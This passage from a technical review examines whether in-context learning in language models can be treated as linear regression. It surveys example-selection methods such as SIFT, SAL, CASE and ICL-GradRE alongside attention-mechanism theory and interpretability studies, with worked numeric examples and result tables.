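When λ′ = β, this equals β times KITE's predictive uncertainty, so the two methods rank the candidates identically if they use the same kernel and KITE's diversity weight is zero.

The derivation of SIFT allows categorical labels, unlike the model with Gaussian noise. A softmax converts the surrogate's linear scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and the information a label provides about the scores depends on those probabilities. With two labels of probability p and 1 − p, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), so a nearly certain label provides little. The derivation replaces this information with its worst case, which becomes a constant multiplying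 the penalty, so the criterion no longer depends on the labels or the unknown probabilities.

The weaker assumptions give only a very loose guarantee. The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the true and fitted distributions over tokens, which can never exceed 1. The constant multiplying σ(z) grows at least with the square of the vocabulary size, and GPT-2, one of the models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The theorem therefore gives a reason to minimise σ(z), but it doesn't give a useful bound on the error.

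SIFT may also choose the same text several times, whereas KITE does not allow repeats. Repeats are reasonable for fine-tuning, because another gradient step on the same text moves the weights further. SIFT still beat nearest-neighbour retrieval by a wide margin on prompts where it chose a single text repeatedly. In-context learning has no obvious equivalent of the extra gradient step.

Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50 texts per prompt, which reduced its prediction error to 73.5% of the original model's when SIFT selected the texts and 78.3% when nearest-neighbour search did. SIFT's advantage was largest on grant abstracts (53.8% against 84.9%) and absent on mathematics problems and legal texts. σ(z) had a correlation of about 0.4 with the remaining error, so it accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in error.

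### Concept vectors and Fisher information

Tang, Peng and Huang (2025), in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, also model the probabilities of labels. They take an embedding f(x, y) from a language model for each text x combined with each possible label y, and write

P(y | x) = α·f(x, y) + R(x, y).

The vector α, called the concept, is the same for all the examples and the query. R is the part of the relationship that the embeddings don't capture. The estimate of α is a least-squares fit whose target is 1 for an example's actual label and 0 for every other label.

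When R is zero and the examples cover every direction of the embedding space, they bound the expected squared error at the query by

(K/n) · λ₁(F(z)F̄⁻¹) · a.

Here n is the number of examples and K is the number of coordinates in the embedding. F(z) is the sum of f(z, y)f(z, y)ᵀ over the labels, F̄ is the average of this matrix over the examples, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The factor a is close to zero when each example's text practically determines its label. Only λ₁ compares the examples with the query, and Tang and colleagues propose choosing examples using 1/λ₁ as a similarity measure. If each text had one embedding x instead of one per label, λ₁/n would equal zᵀ(Σxxᵀ)⁻¹z, which is the predictive uncertainty with β set to zero.

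Five examples with five possible labels cover at most 25 directions, so F̄ usually has no inverse. In that case, Tang and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse and add a penalty for the part of the query's embedding that the examples don't cover. Another theorem adds terms for a nonzero R, so the theory allows some departure from linearity. However, the theory describes a procedure that takes embeddings from a language model and computes the answer with a separate formula. An ordinary prompted model may do something different with the same examples.

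Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), two of whom belong to the same group, later write in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* that the linear probabilistic model "may not fit with existing LLMs". They let the answer follow any smooth family of distributions P(y | x; α). Pre-training fixes this family, and the examples affect only the model's estimate of α. In their account, the model uses maximum likelihood to pick the α̂ that makes the labels in the prompt most probable, then samples its answer from P(y | z; α̂).

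They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the inferred one, averaged over answers drawn from the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions agree.

The size of the error depends on how precisely the examples determine α, which Fisher information measures. If a small change in α would greatly change the probabilities of the answers to x, then the answer to x gives a lot of information about α. The Fisher information J(x) is minus the expected matrix of second derivatives of log P(y | x; α) with respect to the coordinates of α. Information from independent answers adds up, and with many examples the covariance of α̂ is close to the inverse of the sum of J(xᵢ).

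The same matrix describes how much an error in α matters at the query. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when α̂ = α, so its Taylor expansion there starts with the quadratic term

½ (α̂ − α)ᵀ J(z) (α̂ − α).

Averaging over the random labels replaces the products of errors with their covariance. The expected risk is then approximately

(1/n) · ½ tr[J(z) J̄⁻¹],

where J̄ is the average of J(xᵢ) over the examples and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Liu and colleagues prove this form for exponential families, which include Gaussian and logistic models, and a more complicated form for other distributions. The risk is low when the examples are informative about the aspects of α to which the answer at the query is sensitive.

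For a linear model with unit Gaussian noise, log P(y | x; α) is −½(y − x·α)² plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to α is −xxᵀ, so J(x) = xxᵀ and J(z) = zzᵀ. The factors of n cancel, and the risk is

½ tr[zzᵀ(Σxxᵀ)⁻¹] = ½ zᵀ(Σxxᵀ)⁻¹z.

This is half the least-squares criterion without the ridge term. With both film reviews in the prompt, both diagonal entries of Σxxᵀ are 4, and the risk is ½ × 5/4 = 0.625. The Gaussian case doesn't need a large n, because the divergence is exactly half the squared difference between the two means.

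Outside the Gaussian case, the formula has the same form but now depends on the distribution of the labels. In a logistic model for positive and negative reviews, J(x) = p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the probability that the review is positive. A review with p = 0.5 carries about 25 times as much information as one with the same embedding and p = 0.99. Since p depends on the unknown α, nobody can compute the best set in advance. One would have to estimate α from the labels seen so far and use that estimate to choose the next example, or use a worst case, as SIFT does.

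The theory of Liu and colleagues still makes other strong assumptions. A single α must govern all the examples and the query, and the model must estimate it by maximum likelihood. The examples must also determine every coordinate of α. In the linear model, five examples with 3,072-dimensional embeddings cannot do this because Σxxᵀ has no inverse, so the ridge penalty is needed again.

The approximation also needs many examples. Liu and colleagues give a bound for exponential families that holds for any number of examples, but its correction terms grow quickly with the number of coordinates. With ten coordinates and every other constant set to 1, the corrections fall below the main term only after roughly 27,500 examples. Such bounds are often pessimistic, but this one gives little support for applying the formula to a five-example prompt.

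### SAL: sampling the language model

SAL (simulation-based active learning) measures the language model's uncertainty directly instead of improving the formula. Mukherjee and colleagues developed it because GO doesn't use the labels already observed, and the logistic example supports their objection.

To evaluate one unlabelled candidate for one query, SAL does the following:

1. Sample an answer to the candidate from the language model, with the current examples in the prompt, and treat this answer as the candidate's label.
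2. Add the candidate and its simulated label to the prompt.
3. Sample two independent answers to the query from the longer prompt, and square the difference between them.

SAL repeats this m times and averages the squared differences. If there are several queries, it takes the largest average. It then selects the candidate with the smallest result, gets its real label from an expert, and starts again with the longer prompt.

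In a linear model, this procedure estimates the quantity that GO computes. Suppose θ has a Gaussian distribution whose covariance, once the candidate is in the prompt, is Σ̂. Both answers to the query then have the same mean, and each has variance zᵀΣ̂z + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the mean, and with it any influence of the simulated label. The expected squared difference is

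2(zᵀΣ̂z + σ²).

The noise is the same for every candidate, so for large m the candidate with the smallest average is the one GO would choose. SAL therefore reproduces the linear rule where the linear model holds, without assuming that model elsewhere.

Choosing a large enough m is a practical problem. In the film-review case with β = 1, adding the review of the cast leaves an uncertainty of 1.8, and adding the review of the plot leaves 4.2. The expected squared differences are 5.6 and 10.4. Even with this clear gap, the selection rule would pick the worse review about 40% of the time with one simulation per candidate, and about 9% of the time with 20.

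The number of calls to the language model that the simulations need grows with the product of candidates, queries, rounds and m. To choose five reviews from the SST-5 bank for one query with m = 1, SAL would need about 85,000 sampled answers to the query, besides the simulated labels, whereas KITE needs none. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the number of calls by having GO shortlist five candidates in each round and setting m to 1. Their experiments therefore test a noisy adjustment to GO's choices. With 20 queries and class labels, the largest squared difference is zero only if the two sampled answers agree for every query, so many candidates may well have tied.

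Across their tasks and models, the average errors compare as follows.

| Tasks | SAL better than GO | Equal | SAL worse than GO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, classification | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Tables, regression | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Abstract patterns | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Text classification | 2 | 1 | 6 |

SAL's clearest success was on abstract patterns, where it cut Falcon-40B's error on a grid-rotation task from 0.80 to 0.01. GO, a linear rule that takes less compute, usually did better on text, where it had good embeddings. Sampling the model plausibly helps most when the features are a poor guide to the task, but many of these differences are small compared with the spread across trials.

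Another weakness of SAL is that it measures how much the model's answers vary, not whether they are correct. Running more simulations would not fix this. In the linear model, a smaller variance means a smaller expected error, but a language model can be consistently wrong. If a set of examples led the model to answer "positive" to every review, the squared difference would be zero and the set would look ideal.

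### CASE: a linear score for the whole set

Purohit and colleagues apply linearity to something they can measure directly, the accuracy of a prompt on a validation set. Their method, CASE, assumes that the score of a set S is

Σ αᵢsᵢ, summed over the examples i in S,

plus noise. Here sᵢ is the average cosine similarity between example i and the validation questions, and αᵢ is an unknown coefficient. This assumes nothing about how the labels arise or how the model combines examples within a prompt, except that their contributions to accuracy add up. The coefficients are the same for every query.

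Learning the coefficients means testing sets, and each test requires calls to a language model. CASE treats this as a bandit problem, in which one learns the reward of each option only by trying it. It keeps the ten sets that currently look best and a shortlist of five challengers. In each round it draws some new sets at random, scores them with the current linear model, and keeps the most promising as challengers. It then finds the pair of leading set and challenger whose order is most uncertain, and tests the set that would most reduce the uncertainty about their difference. The measured accuracy updates the coefficients by regularised least squares. CASE stops when no challenger could plausibly beat a leading set by more than a small margin.

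Each set in the experiments had five worked solutions, one from each of five clusters of the training data, which ensured some diversity. Compared with EXPLORA, an earlier search method from the same group, CASE cut the number of model calls from 9,986 to 1,420 on TabMWP, a set of mathematics problems about tables, and from 3,619 to 480 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On AquaRat, another mathematics test, it needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA, which stops after ten iterations. Purohit and colleagues chose the sets with Mistral-7B and reused them with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose accuracy was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher than with EXPLORA on four of the five datasets and 1.2 points lower on the fifth. The theoretical guarantee is weaker because it assumes that the search has already found a good group of sets, which Purohit and colleagues leave to be proved later.

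An additive score counts two equally useful items as twice as helpful as one, which is wrong when one is a copy of the other. Hübotter and colleagues make this criticism of data-selection methods based on influence functions. It applies equally to CASE's formula, although drawing examples from different clusters makes near copies less likely.

In an ablation to test the linear score by itself, Purohit and colleagues fitted the linear model once to a collection of tested sets and used the set with the highest predicted score. Accuracy fell on all five datasets, by as much as 13.8 points on questions about financial reports. Ignoring the linear model and using the set that had performed best in a single test was better on every dataset, by 0.2 to 8.2 points. The linear score seems more useful for deciding which set to test next than for predicting which set is best.

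## The case from mechanism: transformers that fit linear models in context

The linear assumption would be more than a convenience if transformers fit linear models to the examples in their prompts. The network would then compute θ, and the least-squares formulas would describe the network itself.

The idea that transformers fit linear models in context comes from experiments on small transformers. Garg and colleagues trained one for *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* from scratch, with 9.5 million parameters, on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt had its own random 20-dimensional coefficient vector w, and each input x was labelled w·x. On new prompts, the squared error divided by the number of dimensions was 0.02 after 20 examples, where least squares is exact, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization can't explain this, because the network saw 32 million coefficient vectors in training,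 and using the best of them for each new prompt would have left an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues also tested linearity directly by holding the examples fixed and computing the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. With 20 or more examples, the gradient pointed almost exactly along w. With fewer, it pointed along the projection of w onto the span of the examples, which is the ridge solution as β shrinks to zero. The network therefore matched least squares even when the examples did not determine w, as in a five-example prompt. Its error rose little when they doubled the query or divided it by 16, and grew slowly outside that range. This is good evidence of local linearity in the query, but the network was trained only on linear functions.

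### What one layer of linear attention computes

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* explains part of this result by analysing a network simple enough to solve. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. It gives each token in the prompt a score that depends on the token being updated, then adds up the tokens' "value" vectors, weighted by these scores. Linear attention omits the softmax that ordinary transformers apply to the scores before this sum.

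Let each token hold a whole example, xᵢ and yᵢ together, and let the last token hold the query z with a zero in place of its label. Suppose that the learned weights make the score of example i equal to xᵢᵀAz, for some symmetric matrix A, and that the value is the label yᵢ. The query's own token adds nothing because its label is zero. Averaging over n examples gives

ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀAz) = zᵀA · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

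The prediction for a query z is z·θ̂, where θ̂ is A times the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples. For a fixed set of examples, the prediction is exactly linear in z, with coefficients that depend on the examples.

Training determines A. The paper proves that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, from a suitable starting point, leads to

A = (Λ + Λ/N + (tr Λ/N) I)⁻¹,

where Λ is the covariance of the training inputs and N is the number of examples in each training prompt. When N is large, A is close to Λ⁻¹. When n is also large and the labels are w·xᵢ, the average of yᵢxᵢ is close to Λw, so the prediction is close to zᵀΛ⁻¹Λw = z·w.

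For the two film reviews, the average of yᵢxᵢ is half the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is (1, 1). Suppose the training inputs had variance 2 in each direction and no correlation, and each training prompt had 12 examples. The matrix in brackets is then 2 + 2/12 + 4/12 = 2.5 times the identity, so A is 0.4 times the identity and θ̂ is (0.4, 0.4). The prediction for z = (2, −1) is 0.4, the same as ridge regression gave with β = 1.

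This agreement ends when the prompt changes. If someone adds a second copy of the review of the cast, the average of yᵢxᵢ becomes (4/3, 2/3), and linear attention's prediction doubles to 0.8. Ridge regression would give about 0.49, because it uses V to account for the overlap between examples. Linear attention has no V, and training fixes A, so each example contributes yᵢxᵢᵀAz/n whatever the other examples contain. One layer of linear attention therefore supports the assumption of a linear response, but it gives no reason to choose examples by zᵀV⁻¹z.

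The missing V also makes the layer sensitive to the distribution of the inputs. If every example's input doubles while the labels still follow the same w, the labels double too. The average of yᵢxᵢ then quadruples, and so does the prediction for an unchanged query, although the correct answer is the same. The paper proves that a single linear layer still fails in this way after training on prompts with many different input distributions. Large softmax transformers were more robust in the paper's experiments. The single layer does work with noisy labels. When the labels are not a linear function of the inputs, its predictions approach those of the best linear predictor as both the training prompts and the test prompt get longer.

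Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, examines how varied the training must be by comparing the error on new coefficient vectors with the error on vectors from the training set. In the limit of long prompts and many training samples, the two errors become equal once the number of distinct training vectors reaches the number of dimensions. A softmax transformer showed a similarly sharp change. The required variety is modest, but in this theory the number of examples per prompt must also grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. Five examples with 3,072-dimensional embeddings are far from meeting that condition, unless nearly everything relevant to the task lies in a few directions.

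### Softmax attention in long prompts

With the same scores sᵢ = xᵢᵀAz and labels as values, softmax attention over the examples computes

ŷ = Σ yᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sᵢ).

For two examples with labels +1 and −1, linear attention gives (s₁ − s₂)/2, and softmax attention gives the hyperbolic tangent of that number, which is not linear in the query. The predictions below use the two film reviews and set A to 0.4 times the identity.

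| Query | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| (4, −2) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| (20, −10) | 4.00 | 0.999 |

The softmax output is a weighted average of the labels, so it can never exceed 1, but a linear function with nonzero slope eventually exceeds any bound. With a finite prompt, a softmax head of this kind can therefore be close to linear only over a limited range of queries.

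*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) shows that the difference between softmax and linear attention disappears in very long prompts if the tokens are Gaussian. If the tokens have mean m and covariance Λ, and each token x gets the weight exp(p·x), the weighted distribution is also Gaussian, with covariance Λ and mean m + Λp. In attention, p is a linear function of the query, so the weighted average over infinitely many tokens is a constant plus a linear function of the query.

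For a prompt of L tokens, they bound the expected squared distance from this limit by a multiple of ln(L)/Lᶜ. The exponent c is positive but depends on the attention weights, the dimension and the spread of the tokens, so convergence may be slow. They also prove that a softmax layer trained on sufficiently long regression prompts comes as close as desired to the lowest possible error. In their experiments with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, linear attention always had the lower error, but softmax attention's error approached it as prompts got longer.

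These results assume a single layer and tokens drawn independently from one distribution. Convergence does not require Gaussian tokens, but without them the limit may not be linear, and labels that are always +1 or −1 are not Gaussian. The independence assumption also makes it hard to use these results to justify a selection rule, because a method such as KITE picks examples to suit the query rather than at random.

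Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, do not require independence. They assume that the sequence of tokens is stationary (its statistics do not drift), ergodic (long averages settle at population averages) and elliptical (a stretched version of a distribution that looks the same in every direction). Softmax attention then converges to

γ(z) · Mz,

where M combines the learned attention matrices with the covariance of the tokens, and γ(z) is a positive number. In the limit, the context affects the output only through its covariance, and the identities of the individual tokens no longer matter.

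Xu and Fang describe the limit as linear, but γ can change with the query. It is constant for Gaussian tokens, but otherwise only the direction of the output is linear in z. In the table above, for example, the ratio of the softmax prediction to the linear one falls from 0.95 to 0.25 as the query grows. If the output is a single number, such as a score for "positive", its direction is its sign.

In this account, one attention head performs one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero coefficients, and a stack of heads performs several. Xu and Fang tested this on Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels, using attention weights they set by hand. With a few hundred examples, the outputs matched the predicted ones almost exactly. For the eight-layer stack, the predicted outputs came from eight gradient steps of size 0.01. If the inputs had unit variance in every direction,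 eight such steps would recover less than 8% of the true coefficients, so the match does not show that the stack performs least squares. Because the weights were set by hand, it also does not show that training would produce this behaviour. Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary and that the elliptical distribution is a modelling assumption. A prompt with five reviews is also much shorter than the ones they tested.

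### A one-dimensional test of regression

A transformer can match the accuracy of least squares on problems like those it was trained on without computing a least-squares fit. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested for this in the simplest case, linear functions of one variable, f(x) = ax + b. Two noiseless points determine such a function, so a network that performed regression would be accurate at any scale. They trained more than 30 small transformers from scratch, with up to 18 layers, and drew a, b and x from various distributions.

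When the test functions resembled the training functions, even many of the small networks had errors close to zero. Naim and colleagues then drew a and b from distributions with a larger standard deviation. This table gives the mean squared error of a 12-layer network trained at a standard deviation of 1. Least squares would have an error of zero in every row.

| Standard deviation of a and b | 12-layer transformer | Average of three nearest examples | Always predicting 0 |
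|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.3 |

The errors came from limits on the networks' output. When a, b and x all lay between −5 and 5 in training, the largest possible value of f was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On a prompt generated by f(x) = 9x, such a network was fairly accurate while the true value lay between −30 and 30. Beyond that range, its prediction stayed near the limit, then became erratic further out. Training on a wider range moved the limits outwards but made predictions for small values less precise. Sorting the examples by their inputs reduced the error in many tests, although order doesn't affect a least-squares fit.

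Naim and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use linear regression. That seems right if linear regression means an exact procedure that works on any numbers, but it is weaker evidence against local linearity. The network followed the line with slope 9, which is outside the range of slopes in the training data, until the output reached its limit. It must have combined the examples into roughly the right linear function, at least within those limits.

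The result also conflicts less than it seems to with the proof that a linear-attention layer handles new coefficients, because linear attention has no softmax to limit its output and the proof assumes long prompts. All these networks were trained on regression problems, not text, so the results don't establish whether a language model does anything similar with film reviews. Researchers who have looked inside language models describe other mechanisms.

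### Kernel regression: a weighted average of labels

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*, propose that language models perform kernel regression:

ŷ = Σ K(z, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(z, xᵢ).

Examples that resemble the query get more weight. Unlike the kernel version of KITE, this method doesn't require fitting coefficients or inverting a matrix.

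Kernel regression is a locally constant method. Its prediction at a query z is the constant c that minimises Σ K(z, xᵢ)(yᵢ − c)², so it changes with z only because the weights K(z, xᵢ) change. Fitting a line instead of a constant with the same weights would be local linear regression. If the examples have labels 1 and 2 at inputs 1 and 2, a straight line predicts 3 at input 3, while kernel regression with a positive kernel cannot predict more than 2.

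The softmax head in the previous formula is exactly kernel regression with K(z, x) = exp(xᵀAz). When all the scores are small, exp(s) is close to 1 + s, and the prediction is approximately

ȳ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)xᵢᵀAz,

where ȳ is the average label. This is linear in the query apart from a constant. When one score is much larger than the rest, the prediction is simply that example's label. So a head can behave like a linear model or like a nearest-neighbour rule, depending on how concentrated its attention is, and the disagreement between the two accounts is partly about which of these situations is typical.

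In the theoretical argument, training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text from a sequence of unseen states. The argument also requires several further assumptions, including that tasks are easy enough to tell apart. Under these assumptions, ideal Bayesian inference gives the same most probable label as a kernel regression once the prompt has enough examples.

The evidence from a real model comes from the May 2023 preprint *In-Context Learning of Large Language Models Explained as Kernel Regression*. Han and colleagues gave labelled film reviews to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each attention head, they averaged the examples' labels, weighting each label by the head's attention to that example. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, this average matched the model's prediction for up to 89.2% of queries and the true label for up to 86.4%.

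That agreement is less striking because both the model and the reconstruction were usually right. The model was right 89.6% of the time. On a two-class task, a predictor that was right 86.4% of the time and made unrelated errors would agree with it about 79% of the time. These are also the best results among 448 heads. The match still suggests that some heads carry a similarity-weighted vote, but the comparison doesn't change anything inside the model, so it can't show that the answer depends on those heads. Han and colleagues add that their theory doesn't explain the effect of example order or the models' tolerance of random labels.

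*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* supports the kernel account for transformers trained on regression. For smooth functions on curved surfaces, the learned scores between the query and the examples correlated highly with a Gaussian kernel. This evidence also comes from networks trained on the task, but it suggests that the functions used in training influence which method a transformer learns.

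### The encode, merge and retrieve circuit

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, studied larger models trained on text, mainly Llama 3 and Falcon, on six sentence-classification datasets. They describe three steps:

1. The early layers encode each input text in the hidden state of the token just before its label. (A hidden state is the vector that a layer holds for a token.) In the film-review prompt this is the "is" in "It is positive".
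2. Some attention heads copy that encoding into the label token, which then holds information about both the text and its label.
3. Later heads at the query's last token find the label tokens whose texts resemble the query, and copy their content.

One experiment cut the connections for each step and measured the accuracy of Llama 3 8B with four examples. The intact model scored 68.55% with the four examples and 50.65% with none.

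| Connections cut in all layers | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Query text to the token before its label | −28.4 |
| Example texts to the tokens before their labels | −30.6 |
| Those tokens to the label tokens | −3.4 |
| Label tokens to the query's last token | −10.2 |

Cutting the same number of randomly chosen connections changed accuracy by less than two points. The circuit therefore affects the answer, which the attention weights in GPT-J could not establish. But cutting the last step removed only a little over half of the 17.9-point benefit of the examples, when it should have removed all of it. Cutting the merging step reduced accuracy much less. Cho and colleagues call the circuit dominant and attribute the remaining benefit to routes that bypass it, such as copying from earlier tokens that already hold a prediction.

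The retrieval step resembles kernel regression, so on its own it suggests a locally constant response in the space where the heads compare texts. The complete circuit implies neither a constant nor a linear response. More than half of the retrieving heads did not favour the correct labels, and much of their output reflects how common each label is in the prompt. The encodings also improve as the prompt gains examples, which is a problem for KITE because its vectors are fixed in advance.

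One of their measurements is more favourable to linear models. On Llama 3 70B, they used 256 labelled inputs to compute an average hidden state for each class, then assigned each query to the class with the nearest average. This rule separates the classes with linear boundaries. It scored 83.2% with states from the final layer and 84.3% with states from layer 34, compared with 66.2% for the model's ordinary answers. The comparison is uneven because the model had only four examples in its prompt. Still, the result indicates that hidden states can be good features for a linear rule, even when the model's own response does not follow that rule.

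### Local task vectors

In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) also traced information through the label tokens, but asked whether the model condenses it into a single summary of the task. They called the hidden state at each example's label a local task vector, and the state at the query's last token, just before the answer, a global task vector. To test what a vector contains, they copied it from a run with real examples into a run without them. For local vectors, the second run contained other examples with random labels.

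These are the best accuracies for LLaMA-7B across the layers they tried, without averaging vectors over prompts.

| Task | Real examples | Global vector copied | Local vectors copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Is a string longer than five characters? | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Is a digit at least 5? | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Is y at least x, for a point (x, y)? | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

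When the task is to name a country's capital, one vector can nearly replace the examples. The examples mostly determine which of its stored associations the model uses. Zheng and colleagues found that erasing the states at the labels did little harm unless they erased all of them. Coefficients fitted to a few country–capital pairs could not produce "Berlin" for "Germany", so a linear model of the labels misses most of what happens in such a task.

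For the string task, accuracy fell gradually as Zheng and colleagues erased more of the states, which suggests that different examples carry different parts of the rule. This is compatible with regression, where several examples jointly determine the coefficients. But knowing where the information is doesn't show how the answer changes with the query, so the account implies neither a linear nor a locally constant response. The results also vary between models, and Zheng and colleagues do not yet know why copying fails in some cases.

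The task in the last row tests the linear idea most directly, because the correct boundary is the straight line y = x. LLaMA-7B got 59% right with eight examples and 67% with 16. The best of the other models, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 75% with 16. By a rough calculation, least squares on 16 evenly scattered points would classify about 90% of new points correctly. The models were handicapped by having to read the coordinates as text, any answer other than 0 or 1 counted as wrong, and all of the models are small by the standards of late 2026. Even so, a linear rule in the data was not enough to make these models respond as a least-squares fit would, and KITE's assumption requires both the linear rule and that kind of response.

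## The case from smoothness: first-order approximation of a real model

Smoothness can justify a linear approximation to a language model without a theory of how transformers work. Softmax, normalisation and most activation functions are smooth, so a model's output changes smoothly with its input embeddings and is approximately linear in them close enough to any reference prompt. This argument applies to real models trained on text, whether or not they perform regression.

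However, the step from one prompt to another cannot be arbitrarily small. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful", for example, moves the input a fixed distance in embedding space. Whether the tangent is still accurate at that distance depends on how fast the gradient changes along the way, which has to be measured.

The softmax head from the previous section gives an example of a good tangent approximation. With the two film reviews in the prompt and A equal to 0.4 times the identity, it predicted 0.38 for the query (2, −1). Suppose we replace the review of the cast, (2, 0), with a more enthusiastic one with the same label. At the reference prompt, the prediction rises by 0.342 per unit of extra praise for the acting, and the tangent uses this rate for a change of any size.

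| New review | Softmax head | Tangent | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 0.537 | 0.551 | 0.380 |
| (3, 0) | 0.664 | 0.722 | 0.380 |
| (4, 0) | 0.834 | 1.064 | 0.380 |

The tangent's errors are 0.014, 0.058 and 0.231, so each doubling of the distance multiplies the error by about four. Assuming no change gives larger errors (0.157, 0.284 and 0.454), but each doubling multiplies them by less than two. In the last row, the tangent predicts a value above 1, which this head can never output.

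### Estimating outputs without running the model

Zhang and colleagues use the tangent to find one set of examples that works well for a whole group of labelled queries. Their main method, ICL-GradRE, has five steps:

1. Draw between 500 and 2,000 random sets of three to eight examples from the example bank.
2. Take a few of these sets, usually five, as reference prompts. For each one, run the model on every labelled query, and record the output and its gradient with respect to the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt.
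3. For every other set, estimate the output as the reference output plus the inner product of the gradient with the difference between the two prompts' token embeddings.
4. Compare the estimated outputs with the correct labels to get an estimated loss for each set, averaged over the queries.
5. Score each example by the average estimated loss of the random sets that contain it, and put the examples with the lowest scores in the prompt.

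The model runs only in the second step. Each reference prompt takes about as much computation as three ordinary passes over the queries, one for the outputs and two for the gradients. Forward selection, which builds a prompt by repeatedly adding the best remaining example, normally needs a model run for every candidate at every step. On Coin-Flip, where the model reads a description of some coin flips and gives the final outcome, the tangent cut the arithmetic by a factor of 37.7 for forward selection and 19.7 for the random sets. On SST-2, a two-class set of film reviews, the factors were 19.0 and 10.8.

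A gradient for a prompt of 128 tokens has more than half a million coordinates, so Zhang and colleagues compress it to 400 by random projection. This preserves inner products to within roughly one twentieth of the product of the two vectors' lengths. Vectors with this many coordinates are often nearly perpendicular, so the error can exceed the inner product itself. In their tests, more than 400 coordinates brought little improvement.

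The tangent also can't represent a second, similar review adding less than the first, an effect central to KITE. The gradient has a separate block for each position in the prompt, so if two swaps leave the layout unchanged, the estimated effect of making both is the sum of their separate effects. The fourth step restores some interaction between examples because the loss is not linear in the output.

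In practice the layout often changes. If the new review is one word longer than the old one, every later word in the examples shifts by one position, and the subtraction compares unrelated words. The embeddings can then be far apart even though the two prompts mean nearly the same thing.

### What the selected examples achieved

The F1 scores below, which combine precision and recall, are for DeepSeek-7B. The middle column gives the best of six other approaches, including random choice, embedding similarity, and a search that fits a Gaussian process to the losses of whole sets.

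| Task | Random choice | Best alternative | ICL-GradRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of lines of poetry | 55.3 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 76.9 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Customer reviews | 78.5 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Is an edge in a graph? | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Modular addition | 66.9 | 67.5 | 80.1 |
| Coin-Flip | 35.3 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 11%, which matches the average relative gain over the best alternative on each task. Most of it comes from poetry (39%) and modular addition (19%), while the gain on the other four tasks is 1% to 2%.

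The large gains over random choice show that the estimated losses carry some information, because all the examples would have had the same score if the tangent had predicted the same output for every prompt. A more direct test compares exact and estimated losses in the same kind of procedure, which shortlists examples by similarity and then picks those with the lowest loss. Using estimated instead of exact losses lowered the F1 score by 0 to 3.4 points. Coin-Flip is the most informative task because random choice and similarity alone both do badly on it, scoring 35.3 and 37.1. Exact losses raised the score to 50.1 and estimated losses raised it to 47.6, so the tangent kept about four fifths of the improvement over similarity alone.

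They also ran the method on a small transformer trained on linear functions of 20 variables. The bank mixed examples from different functions, while the queries all followed one of them. With 1,000 random sets, the average estimated loss was 3.7 for examples from the queries' function and 5.4 for examples from another function, though the losses in the second group varied a lot. The method then selected examples from the queries' function, which choosing by similarity did not do reliably.

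When Zhang and colleagues used the first-order approximation for forward selection, the errors could be high while the prompt had only a few examples, probably because a single swap changes a larger share of a short prompt. Starting the estimates after the third example gave the same performance as running the model throughout.

### The error table

Zhang and colleagues tested the approximation itself on SST-2 by comparing estimated with actual outputs at various distances from a reference prompt. They measured distance as the length of the difference between a prompt's embedding and the reference prompt's embedding, divided by the length of the reference embedding. The output is the model's logit, its raw score for a class before conversion to a probability.

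They define the error as

((estimated output − actual output) / actual output)²,

averaged over the queries. Because of the square, an error of 1% means that the estimate is typically off by 10% of the output. The next table gives the published figures for four models, with the square root of each in brackets.

| Distance | DeepSeek-7B | Llama-13B | CodeLlama-34B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
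| 15–20% | 0.21% (4.6%) | 0.06% (2.4%) | 0.06% (2.4%) | 0.68% (8.2%) |
| 20–25% | 0.30% (5.5%) | 0.08% (2.8%) | 0.06% (2.4%) | 1.9% (14%) |
| 25–30% | 0.51% (7.1%) | 0.09% (3.0%) | 0.08% (2.8%) | 2.4% (15%) |
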